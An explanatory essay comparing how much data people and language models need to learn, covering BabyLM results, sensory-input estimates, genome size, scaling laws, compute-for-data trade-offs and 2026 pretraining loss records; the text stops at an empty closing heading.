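Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has estimated that models need about a thousand times as much data as people, while Patel puts the figure at close to a million times. Both figures are possible, depending on the model and on what counts as a person's data.

| Person's data | Model's data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 40 billion tokens, counting the senses | 40 trillion tokens | 1,000 |
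| 100 million words by age 13 (133 million tokens) | 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla, 2022) | 10,500 |
| 100 million words by age 13 (133 million tokens) | 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3) | 110,000 |
| 200 million tokens by adulthood | 40 trillion tokens (Llama 4 Scout) | 200,000 |
| 200 million tokens by adulthood | 200 trillion tokens | 1 million |

The 40 billion tokens in the first row come from Patel's rough estimate that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the gap were a thousandfold in text alone, the model would have been trained on only 200 billion tokens, in the range of GPT-3 in 2020. Patel's figure holds only for a model at the top of his range.

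Some published figures also result from arithmetic errors. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives the difference as "three to four orders of magnitude", but the numbers it cites, 15 trillion tokens and 100 million words, differ by more than five.

These ratios don't measure the data gap for any particular skill. A model that trains on 40 trillion tokens also learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a great deal of trivia, and no one knows how much of the text it needed for, say, English grammar. Researchers can find out by training a model on as much text as a child gets and testing what it can do.

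### Training on a child's share of text

BabyLM has run this experiment every year since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for the fourth round. Entrants in the main track may use up to 100 million words of text, and those in a smaller track up to 10 million. They may choose any network design and training method, but the model can go through its text only about ten times. The organizers introduced this limit in 2025 because hundreds of repetitions had been improving scores, and children don't hear everything hundreds of times.

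The standard 100-million-word collection includes 28 million words from conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified version of Wikipedia. Entrants may replace any of it with other text.

Most of the tests check which of several sentences a model assigns the highest probability. In BLiMP, a test of grammar, one of two nearly identical sentences contains an error, such as "the keys is on the table". Entity Tracking describes objects moving between boxes and tests whether the model can identify what a box now contains. GlobalPIQA covers everyday physical actions. Other tests compare a model with people directly, for example by checking whether the words it assigns a low probability are the ones people read slowly.

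*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the public standings in the 10-million-word track as of September 8, 2026. The top entry scored 42.25 overall and came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that designed and ran the research itself. The best entry from another team scored 41.80. The overall score averages nine measures on different scales, so the individual tests are more informative. The table gives the range among ten leading models.

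| Test | Scores | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 67–73% | 50% |
| Entity Tracking | 17–29% | 20% |
| GlobalPIQA (physical common sense) | 36–41% | 37.5% |

(The figure of 20% for Entity Tracking assumes five possible answers, as in the previous year's version.)

A two-year-old has heard about ten million words. From that much text, the models learned a fair amount of grammar but almost nothing about where objects are or how they behave. A two-year-old couldn't take the GlobalPIQA test either, but does know that after someone moves a toy from the shelf to the box, the toy is in the box.

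With 100 million words, the results on grammar are much better. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In the first round, the winners beat Llama 2 on the competition's own evaluation, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). Most of a large model's trillions of training tokens therefore seem unnecessary for telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the data gap between people and models on this task may be small.

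### What still separates these models from children

The gap is larger on tests of meaning. The 2025 entries fell well short of both people and the large Llama model on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding. In a study that received an award from Charpentier and colleagues, models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at noticing when a speaker broke conversational norms, such as giving relevant answers.

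Training on more realistic data doesn't solve this. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos recorded around individual children aged 6 to 36 months. With more text, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved more slowly on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text.

Even the results on grammar need qualification. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared representative models from three rounds of BabyLM and related studies and found that they generally don't reach human level on tests of syntax. BLiMP lets a model choose between two sentences, though people can judge one on its own. Most of the models went through their training text three to ten times, and that text was often unlike what a child hears. Only about a tenth of the 2024 winner's text was speech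 directed at children.

The competition's rules also allow some outside knowledge, because another language model can write part of the training text as long as the words it writes count toward the limit. That model may have been trained on trillions of tokens, so a good score doesn't always show what a model can learn from 100 million words alone.

Children also seem to get better at learning as they go. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports that children's word learning speeds up as they encounter more language, while language models' word learning does not, even when they train on speech directed at children. If this holds beyond early childhood, the data gap for vocabulary widens with age, so no single ratio describes it.

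Children may need less data than models partly because they choose what to pay attention to and can ask questions. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by Gwern, grants that always picking the most useful next example could in theory explain the entire gap. But children don't choose especially well, and may watch the same video hundreds of times. In 2025 BabyLM let models learn from a teacher model's feedback, but none of them beat the best models that learned from text alone.

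### Information from the senses

A child who hears the word "zebra" usually has a zebra, or a picture of one, in view. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has argued that counting words therefore misses nearly all of a child's data. In a 2024 lecture, he estimated that a child receives about 1.15 petabytes through the optic nerves by age four, assuming 2 million fibers that each carry 10 bytes per second over 16,000 waking hours. He estimated a large language model's training text at 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes. By these estimates, the child has received about 57 times as much data as the model by age four, and at the same rate would have received about 170 times as much by age 12.

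The LessWrong post corrects several of these inputs. Measurements of guinea pig retinas suggest that a fiber carries about 10 bits per second, not 10 bytes. The two eyes see much the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20% to the information from the first. The corrected estimate for a 12-year-old is 12 million bits per second for 200 million waking seconds, or 300 terabytes. Training sets have also grown to 40 trillion tokens.

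| Assumptions | Visual input by age 12 | Text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's figures | 3,450 terabytes | 20 terabytes | 170 |
| LeCun's eye, 40 trillion tokens | 3,450 terabytes | 80 terabytes | 43 |
| Measured retina, text as stored | 300 terabytes | 80 terabytes | 4 |
| Measured retina, text at 4 bits per token | 300 terabytes | 20 terabytes | 15 |

The last row is the fairest of these comparisons because it counts information for both the child and the model. By this measure, a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much information as a frontier model's training text contains.

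But most of what the eye sends is repetitive, as when someone stares at a wall, and Gwern adds that small networks can learn images fairly easily. In programs that generate pictures from a description, the part that processes the description is often far larger than the part that produces the picture. If we count only the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister found in human behavior, a 12-year-old has taken in 2 billion bits, and the text contains 80,000 times as much. The useful amount is probably between these extremes, but that range is wide enough to support almost any conclusion.

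Patel and Byrnes both point out that people born blind are not at a severe disadvantage in general intelligence, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the volume of sensory data. Byrnes thinks vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain, though he gives the figure from memory. If he is right, a blind 12-year-old has received about 3 terabytes of sensory data, roughly a seventh as much information as the text.

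The LessWrong post, however, suggests that hearing, touch and the sense of the body's position might together supply as much data as vision. A blind child would then still receive far more data than the model. A blind child can also still connect many words to things, for example by holding a cup while hearing the word for it. So the evidence from blindness refutes the idea that the number of bits alone matters, but it doesn't show that a child could learn as well from words alone.

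Deafblind people are a harder case for LeCun's argument because they lack both main sensory channels, sight and hearing, and can still become highly competent. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. That claim is doubtful for a deaf child whose family signs fluently, because the child may see about as much language as a hearing child hears.

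BabyLM has tested a small version of the idea by offering training data that pairs text with images. So far, no entry trained this way has beaten the organizers' baseline models. But few teams have tried, and captioned still images are a poor substitute for a child's experience.

### What fits in a genome

Another common reply is that evolution served as the brain's pretraining. A baby inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection, whereas a language model starts from random weights.

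The size of the genome limits how much a baby can inherit. The genome's 3 billion bases hold at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which would be right if each base took up a byte.) Patel estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, those parameters take up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much as the genome. If frontier models stored only 2 bits per parameter, as small models can, they would still hold over 1,600 times as much as the genome.

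Evolution can't have specified a trained network connection by connection, because the genome is too small. The brain has 100 trillion synapses, so if the whole genome did nothing but set their strengths, it would have one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

Evolution could have specified the machinery that does the learning, which takes much less space. The program that trains a language model can be a few hundred lines long, and the genome has room for tens of thousands of programs that size. The inherited machinery could include the layout of the cortex, the rule for changing synapses, and the drives that determine what a child tries to do. Patel mentions researcher Adam Marblestone's view that evolution's most important discovery was the brain's loss functions, the goals that its various parts learn to meet.

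A compact goal such as curiosity can achieve a lot. Early game-playing programs failed at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must explore many rooms before earning much. Agent57, a later program that rewarded itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used set, according to the LessWrong post. But it needed a great deal of play, and Byrnes doubts that inherited drives explain much of the data gap.

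The line between inherited weights and inherited machinery isn't completely sharp, because a short rule can generate a large pattern. The LessWrong post describes a 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues, who trained a network on simple grids of cells that changed according to random rules before showing it any language. About 160 million tokens of this data made later training 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and worked better than ten times as many tokens of web text. A genome could in principle wire up a brain with similar general habits, but a 1.6-fold speedup is tiny compared with a 100,000-fold gap.

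Hinton's argument depends heavily on whether people inherit detailed knowledge or better learning machinery. If babies inherited detailed knowledge, the brain's own learning algorithm could be mediocre. But the genome is too small to hold much of that knowledge, so the evolutionary explanation has to rely mainly on better machinery. Accepting that explanation is nearly the same as accepting that the brain is better than backpropagation at learning from little data.

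### Games without familiar cues

Much of what an adult brings to a new task comes from earlier experience. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this experience helps by preventing players from using it. They used a simple game with platforms, ladders, spikes, monsters, a key and a door. Someone who has never played it still guesses that ladders are for climbing, spikes are dangerous and keys open doors.

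Dubey and colleagues then made versions of the game that hid these cues. In one, plain blocks of color replaced the recognizable objects. Others added distracting objects, disguised which surfaces a player could stand on, made similar things look different or turned the game on its side. When several of the main cues were missing at once, the time people needed rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. They explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorizing sequences of moves. Hiding what objects were and what they were for had little effect on a learning program, which had started with no knowledge of objects.

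So familiar cues made people at least ten times faster in this game. Their prior knowledge probably helped even more than that, because even in the hardest version they still knew how to work the controls, how to follow a moving shape and that objects persist. A program that starts from nothing lacks all of that. A commenter on the LessWrong post cites a study that instead gave a program hand-written assumptions about objects, physics and goals. The program then learned Atari-style games nearly as quickly as people did.

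Priors like these are a good explanation for tenfold or hundredfold gaps in the data needed to learn a new game. They cannot by themselves explain the gap in language, because children have to acquire most of their priors from the same few years of experience that we are counting as their data.

### Two hours of Atari

Programs that start from nothing have also become much better at learning from little play. The Atari 100k test allows a program 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, makes up for the limited play by learning a model of how the game responds and using it to look ahead before acting. It also goes back over old moves to learn more from them as its judgment improves.

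The usual scale assigns 0 to random play and 1 to a human player. EfficientZero V2's median was 1.29 and its mean 2.43, which its developers described as superhuman. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. These are some of its best and worst results, as given by the LessWrong post:

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
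| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program does best in games of quick reactions, where points come often, and worst in games where a player has to explore or plan for a long time before scoring. In nine of the games, the human score was higher than every deep-learning program's in the comparison. Dubey's experiment suggests this is because a person who sees a detective game already has some idea of what a detective is looking for.

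Byrnes objects to describing this as two hours of experience. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, played 40 million games against itself. Byrnes says he would still consider 40 million an important number even if the program had played only 100 of those games with the real rules and imagined the rest. People can also rehearse in their heads, but they take in little from their surroundings while they do, so rehearsal takes time away from learning from the world.

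I would count imagined play separately from real play, because it uses computing time rather than new data. If we count only real play, a network that began with no knowledge matched people in more than half of these games, even though the people had a lifetime of experience. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that gradient-based learning is inherently 100,000 times worse than the brain. Gwern reaches a similar view from other narrow comparisons, including experiments that raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with that of artificial networks.

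### A trained model on a new task

Hinton told the MIT CBMM panel that a trained model also has a rich prior, so on a new task it is not nearly as far behind a student as the data gap suggests. For tasks that a prompt can explain, he was largely right. According to the LessWrong post, a frontier model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software after reading its documentation once. The post also cites ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of changing colored grids and apply it to a new grid. Models have improved greatly on these puzzles in the past two years, without getting more examples per puzzle. A commenter notes that the puzzles also favor people, who have spent their lives looking at shapes.

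But this ability appears only after a lot of training. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM entries by putting examples in the prompt, but found that models trained on 100 million words couldn't reliably learn from them. They cite evidence that the mechanism for continuing a pattern in the prompt develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Ten passes through 100 million words provide about 1.3 billion tokens. A two-year-old has heard fewer than 13 million tokens and can learn a new word from a few examples. On these figures, a model needs 200 to 400 times as much language before it can learn quickly. The threshold comes from ordinary training methods, and better ones might lower it.

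Patel's objection concerns skills that are too large for a prompt. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts to help add a professional skill to a model already trained on much of the internet. The experts write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes, and companies that supply this material earn billions of dollars a year. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times.

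The model produces those attempts itself, so they aren't all data in the same sense as text. A verdict of right or wrong supplies at most one bit, so a thousand attempts at a problem bring in at most 1,000 bits from outside, about as much as 250 tokens of text. Some of the apparent waste comes from this limited feedback, and a student who got marks but no explanations would also learn slowly.

The experts' examples are harder to explain away, because they come from outside the model and it has already been trained on a broad range of material. Companies may buy more examples than a model needs to learn a job, since they want reliable performance across many variations of the job and can spread the cost over millions of users. No one seems to have trained people and models on the same new profession and counted the examples each needed. One commenter on the LessWrong post puts the remaining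 gap at about a hundredfold. If that guess is right, the gap for a trained model is a thousandth of the gap in raw text, but still much larger than Hinton's comparison with the undergraduate suggests.

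## Whether larger models and more computing can close the data gap

A larger language model can reach the same loss with less text, but the standard scaling law implies that even an infinitely large one would reduce the text needed by only a factor of seven to nine compared with a well-proportioned model. The data gap between models and people is at least 100,000-fold. Researchers have also learned to use more computing to reduce the data needed for training from scratch, by about another factor of four. Nobody has tried any of this in a network as large as the brain.

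### What an infinitely large model would save

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula to the losses, now known as the Chinchilla law after the model they built with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss in nats per token (one nat is about 1.44 bits), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited data. A and B set how large these terms are, while the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

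Training takes computing roughly in proportion to N × D, so with a fixed budget, a model with 1% more parameters has to make do with 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the size term by α percent of its value, and the missing tokens raise the data term by β percent of its value. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size term. To end up with the same loss, it can let its data term grow to that total, which it reaches with fewer tokens, D′:

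B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, so D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, refitted the law to data they recovered from one of the original paper's charts, and got different constants. The saving hardly changes:

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Data saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu, 2024 | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |

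For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected constants give a size term of 0.081 and a data term of 0.075. An infinitely large model would match its loss with about 190 billion tokens, still nearly a thousand times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel rounds the result of this calculation to a factor of ten and uses it to argue against the suggestion that models will learn as efficiently as people once they have as many parameters as the brain has synapses. He concludes that people "are on a different scaling curve altogether".

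The law predicts a high loss for a brain-sized network trained on 200 million tokens. With 100 trillion parameters, the size term almost disappears, but the data term is 1.92. A model with only 54 million parameters would reach the same loss after training on 1.4 billion tokens.

Patel's factor of ten assumes a model with the best balance of size and data, and many models are far from that balance. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models train on up to 100 times as much text for their size as the scaling law recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At that extreme, the size term is more than five times the data term, and an infinitely large model could perform as well with about 1/160 of the text. Developers therefore create some of the data gap by choosing smaller models to save money. But cutting 40 trillion tokens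 by a factor of 160 would still leave 250 billion, over a thousand times as many as a person gets.

### How far the law can be trusted

The law assumes that size and data contribute separately, so an extra token helps a huge model as much as a small one. If huge models learned more from each token, the data term would shrink as N grew, and the saving could be much larger. No theory requires the terms to be separate, and Hoffmann and colleagues chose a form that fitted their models well. But dropping the assumption doesn't necessarily increase the saving. An earlier law, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, lets size and data interact, and the same calculation with that law gives a saving of little more than twofold.

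A more serious problem is that the brain is far outside the range the experiments covered. Most of the models used to fit the Chinchilla law had many more training tokens than parameters, and the recommended ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. A person has about 500,000 synapses for every token of language, which is 10 million times as many connections per token as a model with the recommended ratio. A curve fitted to such models could easily be wrong for the brain. As *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out, we don't know how large networks have to become before extra size stops making them more data-efficient.

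The law also describes models trained in one particular way, with each token used about once. Its constants could differ for another training method, and the experiments below suggest that they do.

Loss may also be the wrong thing to compare. Gwern Branwen, who wrote the essay on catapulting, notes that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, although people are far better at most tasks that involve understanding. If so, people do badly on loss, and a better Chinchilla curve would not describe their advantage, which lies in what they can do with the little text they have read. We can't use a scaling law for loss to estimate how much data a network would need to acquire those abilities.

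Evidence from brains doesn't favor size as the main explanation. Branwen observes that people with smaller brains are only slightly less intelligent on average, and that some children who lose an entire hemisphere early in life develop surprisingly well. Chimpanzees have less than a third of a human's brain volume and often seem about as ingenious as some people. These observations fit the law's prediction that a network with far more connections than data loses little when half its connections disappear. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that people learn from so little data because they have 100 trillion synapses rather than, say, 50 trillion.

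### Spending computing instead of data

The simplest way to get more out of a text is to train on it again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that, for their models, training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on fresh text, but the benefit of further repetition faded quickly. This also matters commercially, because the computing used for pretraining has been growing about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text has been growing by only about 3%.

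Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a language model could do with a fixed 200 million tokens of training text and unlimited computing. This is also Patel's estimate of how much language a person takes in by adulthood. With standard training, the networks soon overfit, meaning that they fit the quirks of their training text and got worse at predicting other text. Too many passes through the text raised the loss, and so did too many parameters. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

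The remedy was mostly a matter of one setting. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step, which discourages a network from relying on connections that help with only a few examples. Developers usually set it to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that their largest networks needed 3.2, about 30 times as much. Once they had retuned weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes for each size, larger networks were always better, and the loss closely followed a simple curve, with N in billions of parameters:

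L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The exponent is three times the 0.34 in the original Chinchilla law, so loss fell much faster with size than that law predicts, but the gains also ran out much sooner. At 1.4 billion parameters, the second term is only about 0.035, so on this curve a brain-sized network would lower the loss by only another 0.035 nats. Size could make models as data-efficient as people only if the curve changes shape beyond the sizes Kim and colleagues tried. Their largest network had 7 parameters per token, and the brain's ratio is about 70,000 times higher.

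Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions helped more. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the text in a different order, so it tends to pick up on different features. Together, three networks of 300 million parameters did better than the predicted limit for a single network of any size. The table shows how much text standard training would need to reach the same loss, relative to the 200 million tokens actually used.

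| Method | Text saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One network with 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.09 times | Measured |
| One infinitely large network, strong weight decay | 2.29 times | Extrapolated |
| Five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times | Measured |
| Infinitely many infinitely large networks | 5.17 times | Extrapolated |

The savings were similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The method can also produce a smaller model. Kim and colleagues had eight networks generate text, then trained a single network one-eighth their combined size on a mixture of that text and the original. The smaller network kept 83% of the improvement.

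In 2014, Hinton made the related suggestion that noisy neurons let the brain get the benefit of averaging many networks without building them. If the brain does this, the experiment may give a rough idea of the benefit, but a fivefold saving in data is small compared with a 100,000-fold gap.

Models already trained on general text can save more data. Kim and colleagues further trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. Eight copies trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion. They reported a 17.5-fold saving in data. Some of the saving came from choosing better settings, which might also have improved the model trained on all 73 billion tokens, and some came from running eight models instead of one.

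*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) describes slowrun, a 2026 benchmark contest in which everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text and can use practically as much computing as they like. BabyLM lets entrants choose their text but limits the number of passes through it. Slowrun is the better test of how far computing can replace data, but BabyLM is closer to a child's situation.

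### Making new training data

Computing can also produce new training text. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) notes that ordinary training treats documents separately and so misses many of the connections between them. Its method first searches the training collection for pairs of related documents, such as the paper that introduced the transformer and a program that implements it (an example from *Continually self-improving AI*, 2026). A model then learns to write one document in a pair from the other. Finally, the model writes new documents based on those throughout the collection, and these are added to the training text.

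The technique improved models with 3 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, when each method used the same amount of computing. The new text can spell out relationships that a model would otherwise have to infer from millions of pages. A person who reads a paper and then works through the program does something similar. The new text can't contain facts about the world that the old text lacked, because a model wrote it from the old text alone.

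Artificial training data doesn't have to contain language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which models trained on changing grids of cells before ordinary text. Each grid, or cellular automaton, follows its own rule, a small neural network with random weights, and the researchers discarded the dull grids. To predict how a grid will change, a model has to work out the rule from the grid's earlier states, which might be good practice for language. In models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters, training on the grids first improved language modeling by up to 6%.

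Seven months later, Stern and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of text. At first they got much the same benefit, a 5.4% lower perplexity, which is roughly the gain the corrected Chinchilla law predicts from training on 1.4 times as much text. Then they reduced the random starting values in the model's token table. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, more than the automata had, and the difference between the two methods disappeared.

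They also compared training on the automata and other artificial data with training on real text, using the same amount of computing. Artificial data never produced a lower loss, even when only 100 million tokens of real text were available and training on real text meant repeating it. Models also soon forgot what they had learned from the artificial data after switching to language.

But equal computing is the wrong standard for judging what a learner can do with little data, because the brain may well use more computing per word than a model does. When Stern and colleagues added the artificial data to the usual training, it helped with 50 million and 100 million tokens of text, even with good starting values. By a billion tokens the benefit was gone. So something like an inherited head start is useful at about the scale of a child's experience, though the gain in these experiments was modest.

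### Branwen's proposal for a more human-like network

Branwen suspects that the brain's large size matters, but only when combined with a different way of training. He proposes training a multi-trillion-parameter network on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset for relatively few steps, with very high learning rates and strong regularization (techniques such as weight decay).

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Training resembles descending into a valley, where each point on the ground is a possible set of weights and its height is the loss. Near the bottom of a simple valley with curvature λ, each step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, the distance halves each time, and the network settles. With a curvature of 30, the factor is −2, so the network lands on the opposite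 side, twice as far away, and soon leaves the valley. A high learning rate therefore throws a network out of narrow valleys and lets it stay only in broad ones. In a broad valley, small changes to the weights hardly affect the answers, which many researchers take as a sign that the network has learned a general pattern rather than a list of examples. Branwen calls the jump between valleys catapulting.

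Branwen relies on two known oddities of neural networks. In double descent, error on new examples rises as a network becomes just large enough to fit its training data, then falls again as the network grows larger. In grokking, a network suddenly learns the rule behind its training examples long after memorizing them. He guesses that brains operate far beyond the peak in double descent, unlike language models, which are trained for economy.

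His account would also explain why people know so little. A network trained this way would perform poorly until late in training and memorize few of its examples. Like the brain, it would generalize well but hold little knowledge per connection.

The proposal is speculative, as Branwen's subtitle acknowledges. Kim and colleagues' results support part of it, since very large networks with unusually strong regularization did learn more from the same text. But the improvement was smooth and leveled off, with no sign of a sudden transition. They tested four network sizes between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which can't rule out a transition at several trillion. Branwen proposes building a network that large and testing it on arithmetic, small images and examples designed to fool it. Earlier work also gives reason for doubt. As Branwen notes, the exponents in scaling laws have stayed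 much the same across very different network designs, and adding images and sound to the training data hasn't changed them much.

### The loss records of 2026

Outsiders could not see how quickly the largest companies' pretraining was improving until November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published losses for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI methods use intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so the predictor's quality is worth tracking.

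OpenAI tested each model on a fixed sample of the company's own code, after pre-training and before any later training. The measure, log-perplexity, is the same as loss in nats (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

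The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and started to fall again with GPT-5.3, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times faster. Other ways of fitting the lines put the speedup at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

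Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Its models' loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's models had kept improving in the years when OpenAI's did not. The two companies used different test data, so their loss values aren't comparable.

An acceleration is surprising under the Chinchilla law. If model size and training data grow by a constant factor every year, each year's fall in loss should be smaller than the last. Something must have changed in 2026, and one possible explanation is that models have begun to learn more from each token.

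The record can't show that, because it doesn't include the number of parameters or tokens. Suppose a model like Chinchilla improves by 0.04 nats. By the corrected law, its developer could have achieved this with 8 times as much text, 7 times as many parameters, or about 2.3 times as much of both. A method that learned as much from one token as the current method learns from eight would have the same effect. Only that method would improve the learning algorithm's data efficiency, but the loss alone can't distinguish it from the other changes. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help, though it still wouldn't separate the effect of more text from that of more parameters.

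The kind of text also matters. OpenAI measures loss on code, so a training mixture with more code could lower the loss even if the model learned no better. Better data has contributed more to past progress than better designs and training methods, at least for small models. Patel and Han combined model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and scored the resulting models on ten benchmarks. Newer text reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while newer designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They caution that text quality may matter less for large models, which have room for a lot of low-quality text.

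Some of the sharp bend may also come from how loss was measured. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the same code takes 900 tokens instead of 1,000, the average loss per token rises by 11% even if the model predicts the code equally well. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change could have hidden real progress before 2026 and made the later fall in loss look more abrupt. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Don't Worry About the Vase considers an artifact possible but unlikely.

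### Delayed scaling

A less exciting explanation for the bend in METR's chart needs no new kind of learning. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The bend coincides with a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply all the improvements it had accumulated and use computing power it previously couldn't. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

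If gw is right, the flat years and the steep months should be averaged together. Loss fell by an average of roughly 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, nearly three times the rate before the bend but well under half the rate after it. The steep fall should also ease once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Anthropic's steadier curve fits this explanation fairly well, since a company that never stalled would have less to catch up on. Cheaper computing and better engineering could account for the whole fall, without models learning any more from each token.

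Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect much of what has made models more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Most of that difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief science officer presented the company's curve, also stresses that loss doesn't depend on this second stage.

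Two broad capability indices also show no bend in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In a preliminary note from December 5, which Techkoll summarizes, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length before answering. Progress in that skill could have raised the indices while the loss was flat, and slower progress in it could have hidden the later improvement in pretraining.

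Testing whether models have become more data-efficient would require a different experiment. OpenAI could train two networks of the same size on the same few billion tokens, one with its 2023 methods and one with its 2026 methods, and compare their losses. It could then repeat the test with 200 million tokens, because a better learning algorithm would help most when data is scarce.

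## Does the data gap bear on when or on whether AI outpaces people?

The data gap bears mainly on when AI will outpace people. The brain shows that a physical system can learn from little data, and models that need far more data have already outperformed people at some difficult work. But nobody knows how soon researchers will find a method as data-efficient as the brain's, or how many jobs AI can master without one.

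### The existence argument

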